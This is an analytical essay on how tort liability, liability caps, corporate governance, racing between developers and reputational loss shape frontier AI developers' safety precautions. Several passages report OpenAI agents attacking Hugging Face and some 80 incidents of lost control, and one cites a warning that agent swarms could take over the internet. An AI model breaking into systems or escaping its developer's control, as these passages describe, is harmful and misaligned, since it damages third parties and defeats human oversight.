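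Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. According to its prospectus, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The board could therefore hold back a profitable model because it might hurt strangers. But the board also decides how much weight each interest gets, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* explains. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to the public.

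Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust partly for that reason. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they elect and can remove a majority of the directors. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can replace directors who favor a reckless release, but they can't block the release themselves.

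The seven co-founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder decisions, so they can outvote investors who want faster releases. They also elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. If most of them can't agree, their votes are divided in the same proportion as the public shareholders' votes, and the share lapses if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the Trust's original design, which a large enough majority of shareholders could change without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. How cautious Anthropic is therefore depends heavily on what its founders believe.

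The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it accepted the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which requires those directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any others. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

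The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, cites this testimony but finds no public sign that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed why the committee asked for the delays, or whether it knew about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The delays show that the committee can slow a release, but not whether it acted out of conviction or to avoid lawsuits.

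Most of the Foundation's directors, who are supposed to supervise the company, also help run it. Only two of the 11, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, sit solely on the nonprofit's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Two is the minimum Delaware set, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

A legal right to refuse profit can also fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). The board reversed its decision, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

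### How a mission changes the incentive

Caring less about money does not by itself make a nonprofit's managers take less precaution. They may worry less about losing money because nobody owns the nonprofit's profit. They may also care more about growth or prestige, and may hope that donors will replace whatever a court takes. The same attitude would make them spend more freely on safety. In the precaution formula, safety spending and damages come from the same organization, so a manager who values each of its dollars half as much chooses the same level of precaution. Damages influence such a manager less when precaution requires giving up something other than money, such as time or a lead over rivals, as it often does at a frontier developer.

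Managers might instead fear damages more, because a judgment takes money from the mission. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the Foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025. The Foundation owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, so it would lose about $2.6 billion if OpenAI had to pay $10 billion. By comparison, it planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026.

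Anthropic's founders are in a similar position. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth roughly $21 billion at the November valuation, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of them. If a judgment cost a founder $1 billion, $800 million of that would come out of planned gifts. A founder who cares about the causes those gifts would fund has as much reason to avoid the judgment as one who planned to keep the money.

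A lawsuit can also target the nonprofit directly. In November 2026 California sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Among other remedies, California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents as one violation, the penalties would total only about $400,000, though giving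 up profits could cost far more.

OpenAI's safety rule complicates this incentive because it requires directors to consider only the mission, so they can't treat damages as a loss to shareholders. They could still argue that a large judgment would leave less money for the mission, but no court has ruled on whether the agreement allows that reasoning.

Leaders may also want to prevent harm for its own sake. We can add this to the formula by letting D stand for the damages the developer expects to pay if an accident happens, and h for the number of dollars its leaders would spend to prevent one dollar of harm to other people. They then minimize

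x + p(x) · (D + h · L)

A liability cap lowers D but leaves h unchanged. For the earlier developer with $150 billion and a 30 percent chance of having to pay, a precaution that halves the 1 percent yearly risk of a $500 billion disaster reduces expected liability by $225 million a year, or by $15 million under a $10 billion cap. The precaution also prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm a year. If the developer's leaders would spend 10 cents to prevent a dollar of harm, that is worth another $250 million a year to them, with or without the cap.

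Now suppose the precaution delays the developer, and its leaders believe the delay would raise a careless rival's yearly chance of causing an equally bad disaster by 0.7 percentage points. They would count that as a cost of $350 million.

| What the leaders count | Yearly value of the precaution without a cap | With a $10 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| Damages only | $225 million | $15 million |
| Damages and harm to others | $475 million | $265 million |
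| Damages, harm to others and the danger from a rival | $125 million | −$85 million |

If the precaution costs $100 million, leaders who care about harm but don't fear a rival will buy it with or without the liability cap, so their concern substitutes for the liability the cap removes. If it costs $400 million, they will buy it only without the cap, so liability adds to their concern about harm. Leaders who fear the rival will buy the $100 million precaution without the cap, but with the cap they would refuse it even if it were free.

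A developer owes damages for its own disaster but not for a rival's, so liability restrains leaders who believe they must build the technology before a rival does. A cap on liability weakens that restraint. If the leaders are right about the danger the rival poses, the precautions that liability encourages do more harm than good, and the cap improves their decision. If they exaggerate the danger, the cap removes a useful check on them. They have reasons to exaggerate, since being first would also make them richer and more famous. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the pace of frontier development on its own. A sincere fear of rivals could explain that, but so could an ordinary wish to keep customers.

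The analysis above treats damages as a price, but a review in the law journal Jotwell argues that tort law is instead a set of rules against wrongful conduct. Leaders who see it that way will try to take reasonable care even if a cap limits the damages they would owe. A liability shield could affect them more than a cap, because they might take it as permission to be less careful.

### Charities and volunteers

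American courts once protected most charities from lawsuits, reasoning that a judgment would divert money donors gave for the mission. Some states gave charities complete immunity. Others let only paying patients sue, or excused a hospital for its employees' mistakes but not for its own. A federal appeals court rejected charitable immunity in 1942, and most states abandoned or narrowed it over the next few decades. Massachusetts still caps what a charity owes for most injuries at $20,000.

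Charities went on running hospitals and schools after they lost their immunity from lawsuits, so the fear that they would be ruined was exaggerated. It is much harder to establish whether they became more careful, because few hospitals of that period systematically counted the injuries they caused, and medicine was changing quickly for other reasons.

The evidence on volunteers is somewhat better. Nearly every state gave them some immunity from liability in the 1980s and 1990s, and Congress passed the Volunteer Protection Act in 1997. *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* (Horwitz and Mead 2009) analyzed these laws alongside national surveys of giving and volunteering, and found a large positive correlation between immunity and volunteering. This suggests that people worry about paying for an accident even when they earn nothing from the activity, but it doesn't prove it, since states where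 volunteering was already popular may have been quicker to protect volunteers.

The study also measured how many people volunteered but not how careful they were, and immunity could attract more volunteers while making them less careful. *Removing Torts* (2025) recommends that lawmakers who grant immunity tailor it to limit such effects. The 1997 act does this by protecting volunteers from claims of ordinary negligence but not gross negligence or recklessness. It also leaves the organization open to lawsuits.

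Immunity seems to matter less when people have no time to think about it. Waisman, in *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan*, reports that critics fault the laws protecting people who help in emergencies for failing to encourage more people to step in. A developer's leaders are more like a volunteer deciding whether to coach a team than someone helping in an emergency, because they have months to consider the legal risk of a release. However, they would mostly lose part of a fortune in a lawsuit, whereas the coach could lose a house.

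### Hospitals and nursing homes

Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals treat similar patients under the same malpractice law, but neither type has a consistently better safety record. In the New York records from the Harvard study, negligence caused a smaller share of injuries at for-profit hospitals, but in the Utah and Colorado records, for-profit hospitals had more preventable injuries than nonprofit ones. Neither comparison measures how the two types respond when the threat of lawsuits grows.

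In *Malpractice Litigation and Nursing Home Quality of Care*, Konetzka and colleagues (2013) measured that response in 2,245 nursing homes in six states from 1995 to 2005. They compared each home with itself as lawsuits became more or less common in its county. When the threat of lawsuits rose, homes raised the share of registered nurses on their staff, and well-staffed homes had fewer pressure sores. Both effects were small. The main results combine nonprofit and for-profit homes, so they don't show whether a charitable mission strengthens or weakens the response.

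### Blood banks

Blood banks, most of which were nonprofits, had a mission that seemed to conflict with precaution. By the 1970s, most states treated blood as a service rather than a product, so a patient who caught hepatitis from a transfusion usually had to prove negligence.

The British social researcher Richard Titmuss blamed the high rate of hepatitis in American blood on payments to donors, which attracted people in poor health. In "Transfused Blood, Serum Hepatitis, and the Coase Theorem" (1974), the economist Reuben Kessel blamed the lack of strict liability. He argued that a blood bank that had to pay for every infection would look for healthier donors, whether or not it paid them. The argument is plausible but was never properly tested. Illinois's highest court imposed strict liability for infected blood in 1970, but the legislature soon reversed it.

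Then HIV entered the blood supply. In January 1983 government scientists met blood bank officials and proposed asking donors directly about their risk of AIDS. Another proposal was to test blood for signs of past hepatitis, which many people at risk of AIDS had also had. The major blood banks resisted both ideas. They doubted that the danger was large, and they feared offending donors and causing shortages that could kill patients. No test for HIV itself was available until 1985.

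The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed these decisions in *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995). It found that officials facing uncertainty had repeatedly chosen the least aggressive option. About half of the country's 16,000 people with hemophilia caught HIV, as did more than 12,000 transfusion patients. The institute recommended that the government consider paying future victims of contaminated blood without requiring them to prove fault.

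The limits on liability may have contributed to the delay. Courts often judged a blood bank by what other blood banks did, so each faced little risk of liability as long as all of them waited. Colorado's highest court did let plaintiffs argue that the whole profession's standard had been too low, but not until 1992. AI developers may gain the same protection if courts accept weak industry practice as reasonable care.

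Still, nobody knows how many infections strict liability would have prevented. It might have done little while officials thought the risk was tiny, because they would have expected few claims. Whether a blood supplier was nonprofit or commercial doesn't explain the failure well either. One commercial plasma company, Alpha Therapeutic, began questioning donors in December 1982, before the major blood banks did, but so few companies made such choices that this proves little. Stanford University's nonprofit blood bank started its own indirect test in 1983, while commercial makers of clotting products were slow to adopt heat treatment against viruses.

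### Youth organizations

In April 2010 an Oregon jury ordered the Boy Scouts of America to pay $18.5 million in punitive damages to a man whom a Scout leader had abused in the 1980s. The trial drew attention to files on suspected abusers that the organization had kept secret for decades. That June, the Scouts made abuse-prevention training mandatory for all registered adult volunteers. In the 1980s they had already introduced training and a rule requiring at least two adults on outings, so the verdict at most strengthened an existing effort.

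The Boy Scouts' largest settlement came much later, after several states extended the deadlines for suing over childhood abuse. The organization filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and about 82,000 people filed claims, many over abuse that had happened decades earlier. Insurers and local councils agreed to provide most of the $2.46 billion settlement. As at DuPont, few of the leaders who had made the original decisions were still there by then.

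Lawsuits probably helped to change youth organizations, partly by forcing them to hand over documents. But prosecutors, journalists, insurers and worried parents were pressing for the same changes. We can't tell from the Scouts' history how much abuse the lawsuits prevented, or how much less the organization would have done to prevent it if its damages had been capped.

### How far these cases apply to AI developers

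The charities had no shareholders expecting a large return and couldn't sell shares to pay a judgment. Anthropic and OpenAI can sell shares, and their staff own stock whose value depends on growth. The two developers will probably respond to ordinary lawsuits, such as those over harm to chatbot users, more like companies than like charities. The evidence on volunteers gives some reason to think that people with a mission care about damages, but the blood banks show that a mission can't be relied on to replace liability. Blood bank leaders wanted to save lives, but they still judged the risk badly when precaution threatened the blood supply.

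AI leaders have less excuse than the blood bankers had for overlooking catastrophe, since many of them warn about it publicly. They also have more to gain from going ahead, and unlike the blood bankers, they can tell themselves that a more reckless organization will go ahead if they don't.

Ben & Jerry's is a closer match in structure, though its disputes were not about injuries. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors, and Unilever couldn't remove them. In 2008 the board opposed closing a Vermont factory, and by its own account Unilever gave way, as *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) recounts.

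In 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever owned, decided to end sales in Israeli-controlled territories. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of its market value in the following months. Unilever overrode the board in 2022 by giving its Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there, and later spun off its ice cream business. Law professor Jesse Fried and doctoral candidate Idan Reiter argue that the board brought about the outcome it had tried to prevent. They see the same conflict at Anthropic and OpenAI, which raise billions from investors who want a profit but let self-appointed people decide how much profit to give up.

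The comparison suggests that owners will tolerate a mission until it becomes expensive, and then fight it. A few weeks of extra testing might cause no conflict, but a year's delay could. Anthropic's founders could hold out longer than the Ben & Jerry's board did because they can outvote public investors. But if they believed that a year's delay would put a careless rival ahead, their voting control would protect their decision to proceed without the delay.

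## Competition between AI developers

A developer that holds a model back for testing may lose customers, staff and investors to rivals that don't wait. The precaution formula does not include this loss. Whether liability can outweigh the loss depends partly on whether the rivals are liable too.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

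In the model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' abilities vary at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, ability mostly decides who wins, but when μ is small, a weaker team can easily get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions.

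Suppose that nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. With n teams, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth e · s more to it than losing. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ / (e · n)

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. More teams mean less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by being reckless.

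Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

In a model of a race between AI developers, knowledge of the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When abilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is almost none if the runner-up is close behind. If teams know only their own abilities, and ability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins, adding teams can reduce the danger because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

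*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the unsafe option. Liability may be less effective at deterring such choices if developers that fall behind also have less to lose in court.

### Adding liability to the race

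The original model contains no courts. To add them, suppose that a winner that causes a disaster must pay damages worth d times the value of winning, while its rivals pay nothing. With e = 1 and abilities unknown, winning is now worth s − (1 − s) · d, and each unit of added risk costs the winner 1 + d. The balance moves to

s = μ/n + d/(1 + d)

again up to complete safety. Liability therefore adds the same amount of safety however many teams are racing.

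The next table solves this version for two equally able teams with μ = 1 and damages equal to a third of the prize.

| Who is liable | Safety of team A | Safety of team B | Chance that A wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Only team A | 71% | 63% | 42% | 34% |
| Both teams | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

If only team A is liable, it loses ground to team B, as critics of one-sided rules would expect. But team B also becomes more careful, because it can stay ahead of a slower rival while taking fewer risks. Making one team liable reduces risk by about two-thirds as much as making both liable.

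That result depends on the two teams being alike. If the exempt team cares less about disasters, shifting the lead toward it is more dangerous. Investors could also respond to a one-sided rule by moving their money to exempt companies, which the model doesn't account for.

Realistic damages may also be small compared with the prize. The developer in the earlier example, with $150 billion and a 30 percent chance of having to pay, expects to pay $45 billion after a disaster. If winning the race is worth $1 trillion, d is 0.045. Making both teams liable to that extent reduces the chance of disaster from 50 percent to about 46 percent, or to 49.7 percent with a $10 billion cap. The cap removes nearly all the benefit of liability, but most of the danger remains even without the cap.

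A liability law that applies to every developer can still constrain some less than others. Start-ups have few assets to lose, and an American court may struggle to collect from a company whose assets are in China.

### Recent models of racing

Economists do not seem to have published a model that combines tort liability with an AI race, but several recent models help show what liability could do.

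*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if a catastrophe would hurt all competing developers equally, its size has no effect on a developer's decision to deploy or delay. Holding back doesn't protect a developer from a disaster its rival causes. But only the developer that caused the harm has to pay damages, so damages can deter a developer that the catastrophe itself doesn't, provided it and the courts survive.

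The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing speeds up AI developers. Gan models the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three developers each divide their computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, it lasts 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. These figures illustrate a scenario based partly on a forecasting group's judgments and are not a forecast.

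In Gan's model, developers hurry because they are competing for a commercial prize and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Competition for the prize explains 65 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. These shares are averages, because the share depends on which cause Gan removes from the model first.

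Liability would directly address the danger a developer imposes on others. If each developer had to compensate the other two in full, they would still compete for the prize. If damages also covered the public's losses, they could in principle outweigh the prize. But a catastrophe in Gan's model destroys what every developer stood to gain, so a court might find little left to collect.

Gan also finds that one developer slowing down achieves much less than a rule that slows them all, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. Requiring every developer to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, five times the usual share, reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 75 percent to about 54 percent. In this model, devoting more computing power to safety is a poor substitute for taking more time. That is a problem for liability if courts find it easier to require developers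 to run a test than to slow down.

If all developers published their findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the race would slow to the coordinated pace. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because knowing that a rival is ahead is different from having the rival's technology. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and Gan notes that foreign rivals could also use the published findings.

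Competition can also make AI safer when customers bear some of the cost of failures. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on a model will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally leads the model's provider to invest more in safety. Fines and audits further increase that investment but reduce profits and might slow adoption. A company that expects lawsuits over its AI product would also have a reason to demand a safer model.

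The effect of liability also depends on which company the law makes responsible. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that invests in a general-purpose system before a specialist company adapts it. In this model, weak safety rules can reduce safety. If a rule binds only the specialist, for instance, the developer may do less on safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference. Liability that falls only on the companies selling AI products could have the same effect.

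### What a month's delay costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a month's delay for testing lost it 10 percent of one month's sales, the delay would cost about $0.56 billion. For the developer that expects to pay $45 billion after a disaster, the delay would save money only if it cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.56/45, or about 1.2 percentage points. If the release carried a 1 percent risk, the delay would cost more than it saved even if it removed that risk entirely.

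Lost revenue overstates lost profit, because the company no longer pays to serve the customers it loses. But customers who leave during the delay may stay away for years. The table shows how the answer changes with the amount of competitive damage. The percentages of sales and company value are invented.

| Effect of a month's delay | Cost to the developer | Cut in risk needed without a cap | Cut needed with a $10 billion cap |
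|---|---|---|---|
| Loses 2% of one month's sales, because rivals delay too | $0.11 billion | 0.25 percentage points | 3.7 percentage points |
| Loses 10% of one month's sales | $0.56 billion | 1.2 percentage points | 19 percentage points |
| Loses 10% of sales for a year | $6.7 billion | 15 percentage points | Never pays for itself |
| Loses 1% of a $1.5 trillion company value | $15 billion | 33 percentage points | Never pays for itself |

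Suppose that all the leading developers are in this position and that a month of testing would cut each one's risk by half a percentage point. Without a cap, the delay saves each developer $225 million in expected damages. That is more than it loses by waiting if its rivals also wait, but less than it loses if they don't. Liability can therefore slow the race, but only if each developer trusts the others to wait. With a $10 billion cap, waiting saves only $15 million, so no developer will wait, whatever the others do.

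However, if developers lose much of their lead with each month of delay, they will hurry with or without the cap. Liability is most likely to change a decision when the delay is short and rivals are likely to match it.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Developers' own policies show that they worry about acting alone. In the 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards that apply as its models grow more capable, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

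Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, it couldn't always tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards needed for future models. The research organization RAND had judged that the highest level of security against theft by foreign states was not yet achievable and would probably need government help.

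Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

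The race model supports that argument only if the remaining rivals are less careful than the company that pauses. If all the teams are equally careful, the race usually becomes safer when one drops out, because each remaining team has a better chance of winning and more to lose from a disaster.

Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do can make a developer more or less cautious. Anthropic says it will try to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. In the delay example, a company that waits only if its rivals wait would want this kind of promise. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge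 the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic's original policy encouraged rivals to be more careful, at least in their stated policies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic also says the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons. It calls the cost of those filters reasonable, so they aren't evidence that it would accept a long delay.

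### The calls for a slower pace

By September 2026, the leaders of the largest developers were publicly asking for a slowdown. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours.

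In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warns that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A liability cap would matter most for harm on that scale, but Amodei does not give the prospect of having to pay for it as a reason for slowing down.

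Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but limits on the speed of progress would depend on other companies and governments. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. One advantage of liability over a voluntary pact is that it could slow several companies without any agreement among them.

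Critics questioned Amodei's motives for proposing a slowdown and doubted that AI developers would follow through. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei answers that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

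On September 29 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from hurrying. The accord could still help plaintiffs prove negligence against a company that ignores it.

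### Whether developers cite liability

Developers do discuss liability, but not as a reason for their own pace. In a follow-up essay in November, Amodei argued that new AI laws should leave existing tort liability intact and that complying with those laws shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but can't ensure safety alone. Both are recommending a policy, and neither claims that the threat of damages has slowed Anthropic.

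In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to serve its mission, and that rivals copy its safety practices once job candidates say they chose Anthropic because of them. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that safety testing could hurt its competitive position, and it presents liability as a danger to shareholders.

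These omissions are weak evidence that liability has no influence. A company has good reasons not to admit delaying a model for fear of lawsuits, since plaintiffs could quote the admission and the public prefers to hear about safety. Its lawyers' advice is normally confidential. A lawyer might also have favored replacing Anthropic's firm promise to pause with goals it can miss, because a plaintiff could use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. But developers openly cite competition as a reason for limiting their precautions, even though this is unflattering. Their statements are therefore better evidence that competition affects the pace of development than that liability has no effect on it.

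## Reputation losses compared with court damages

Some sceptics argue that AI companies fear reputational damage more than lawsuits, so a liability cap would leave the stronger threat in place. Economists have tested similar claims in other industries by measuring how much value a company loses after bad news and how much of that loss comes from fines and damages.

### How economists measure a damaged reputation

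An event study estimates how a piece of news changed a company's share price. Economists first use past prices to predict how the shares would have moved without the news, and then subtract the prediction from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, α is 0 and β is 1. If its shares fall 4 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, the abnormal return is −5 percent, a loss of $5 billion. If investors expect fines, damages and cleanup to cost $3 billion, the other $2 billion is the reputational penalty, the value the company loses because customers, investors or staff trust it less.

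The reputational penalty is estimated by subtracting other costs from the company's loss in market value, so an error in any of those figures changes the estimate. Economists rarely know what fines investors expected, so they often use the fines the company eventually paid. The remainder can also include costs that have little to do with trust, such as the cost of obeying a rule the company used to break. One company's share price is too erratic to separate these effects, so researchers average over many cases.

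### Harm to customers and investors

Reputational penalties are large when a company has cheated the people it depends on. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 companies that the US securities regulator had pursued for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times as large. Investors who have been deceived will demand better terms before they give the company more money.

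Air crashes also hurt the airline's own customers. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's shares fell by about 2 percent after a crash that was its fault, but did not change significantly after other crashes. They attributed less than half of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damage to the airline's reputation. But Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, put the average loss to shareholders at about 1 percent of the airline's value, far below the full cost of a fatal accident.

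### Harm to strangers

Pollution mostly injures people who don't buy from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that broke environmental laws. According to Mirova's summary of the same title, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured abnormal returns over the two days around the first press report of each. They then compared the losses with the fines, which they could document in 148 cases.

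The companies' shares lost about as much value as the legal penalties would cost, and they lost more when those penalties were larger. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law, rather than reputation, is the main check on polluters. The comparison is limited because they knew the fines in fewer than a third of the cases. However, *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the result with the original data and again found no significant reputational penalty, on average, in more recent cases.

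These studies suggest that reputation protects an AI developer's users and business clients better than it protects strangers. A bank that finds that a model has leaked its records can switch to a rival, and parents can stop paying for a chatbot that endangers their children. But if a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, the product is still just as useful to the developer's customers. They might fear that someone will use the model to engineer a pathogen, but cancelling one subscription would hardly change that risk.

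Accidents involving agents may fall between these cases. When an agent breaks into a stranger's computers without being asked to, business clients have reason to wonder what it might do on their own. The developer could lose more customers over such an accident than over a criminal's misuse of its model, even if both did the same damage.

### How reputation changes the effect of a cap

The table adds reputational penalties to the earlier example, in which a developer has $150 billion and a 30 percent chance of having to pay, and a precaution halves the 1 percent yearly risk of a $500 billion disaster. The penalties are invented averages and come on top of any damages. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, they are 0, 1 and 10 percent of its value.

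| Reputational penalty after the disaster | Yearly value of the precaution without a cap | With a $10 billion cap | Share of the incentive the cap removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $225 million | $15 million | 93% |
| $15 billion | $300 million | $90 million | 70% |
| $150 billion | $975 million | $765 million | 22% |

The cap reduces the precaution's value by $210 million in every row. If the precaution costs $100 million a year, the developer buys it in all three cases without the cap, but only in the last with it. In this example, reputation can therefore replace the missing liability only if the reputational penalty is more than $17 billion. If harm to strangers brings almost no reputational penalty, as with the polluters, the first row applies and a cap removes nearly all of the incentive.

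### What else an AI disaster could cost a developer

Ordinary pollution cases may be a poor guide to a catastrophe, because a catastrophe could bring new regulation for the whole industry. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (1994) that the shares of 47 other chemical companies fell too, apparently because investors expected stricter rules. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report the toxic chemicals they stored and released.

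An accident at one AI developer could similarly hurt all developers, but this shared loss gives each one only a weak incentive to prevent accidents. If an accident led to rules that cost three developers $30 billion each, the one responsible would bear only a third of the total. A careful developer would also suffer for its rivals' mistakes, which makes a good safety record less valuable.

The companies could try to protect their shared reputation by setting common standards. After Bhopal, the chemical industry adopted a voluntary program called Responsible Care. But in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies did. The program then lacked strong penalties for members that fell short, as the White House accord does now.

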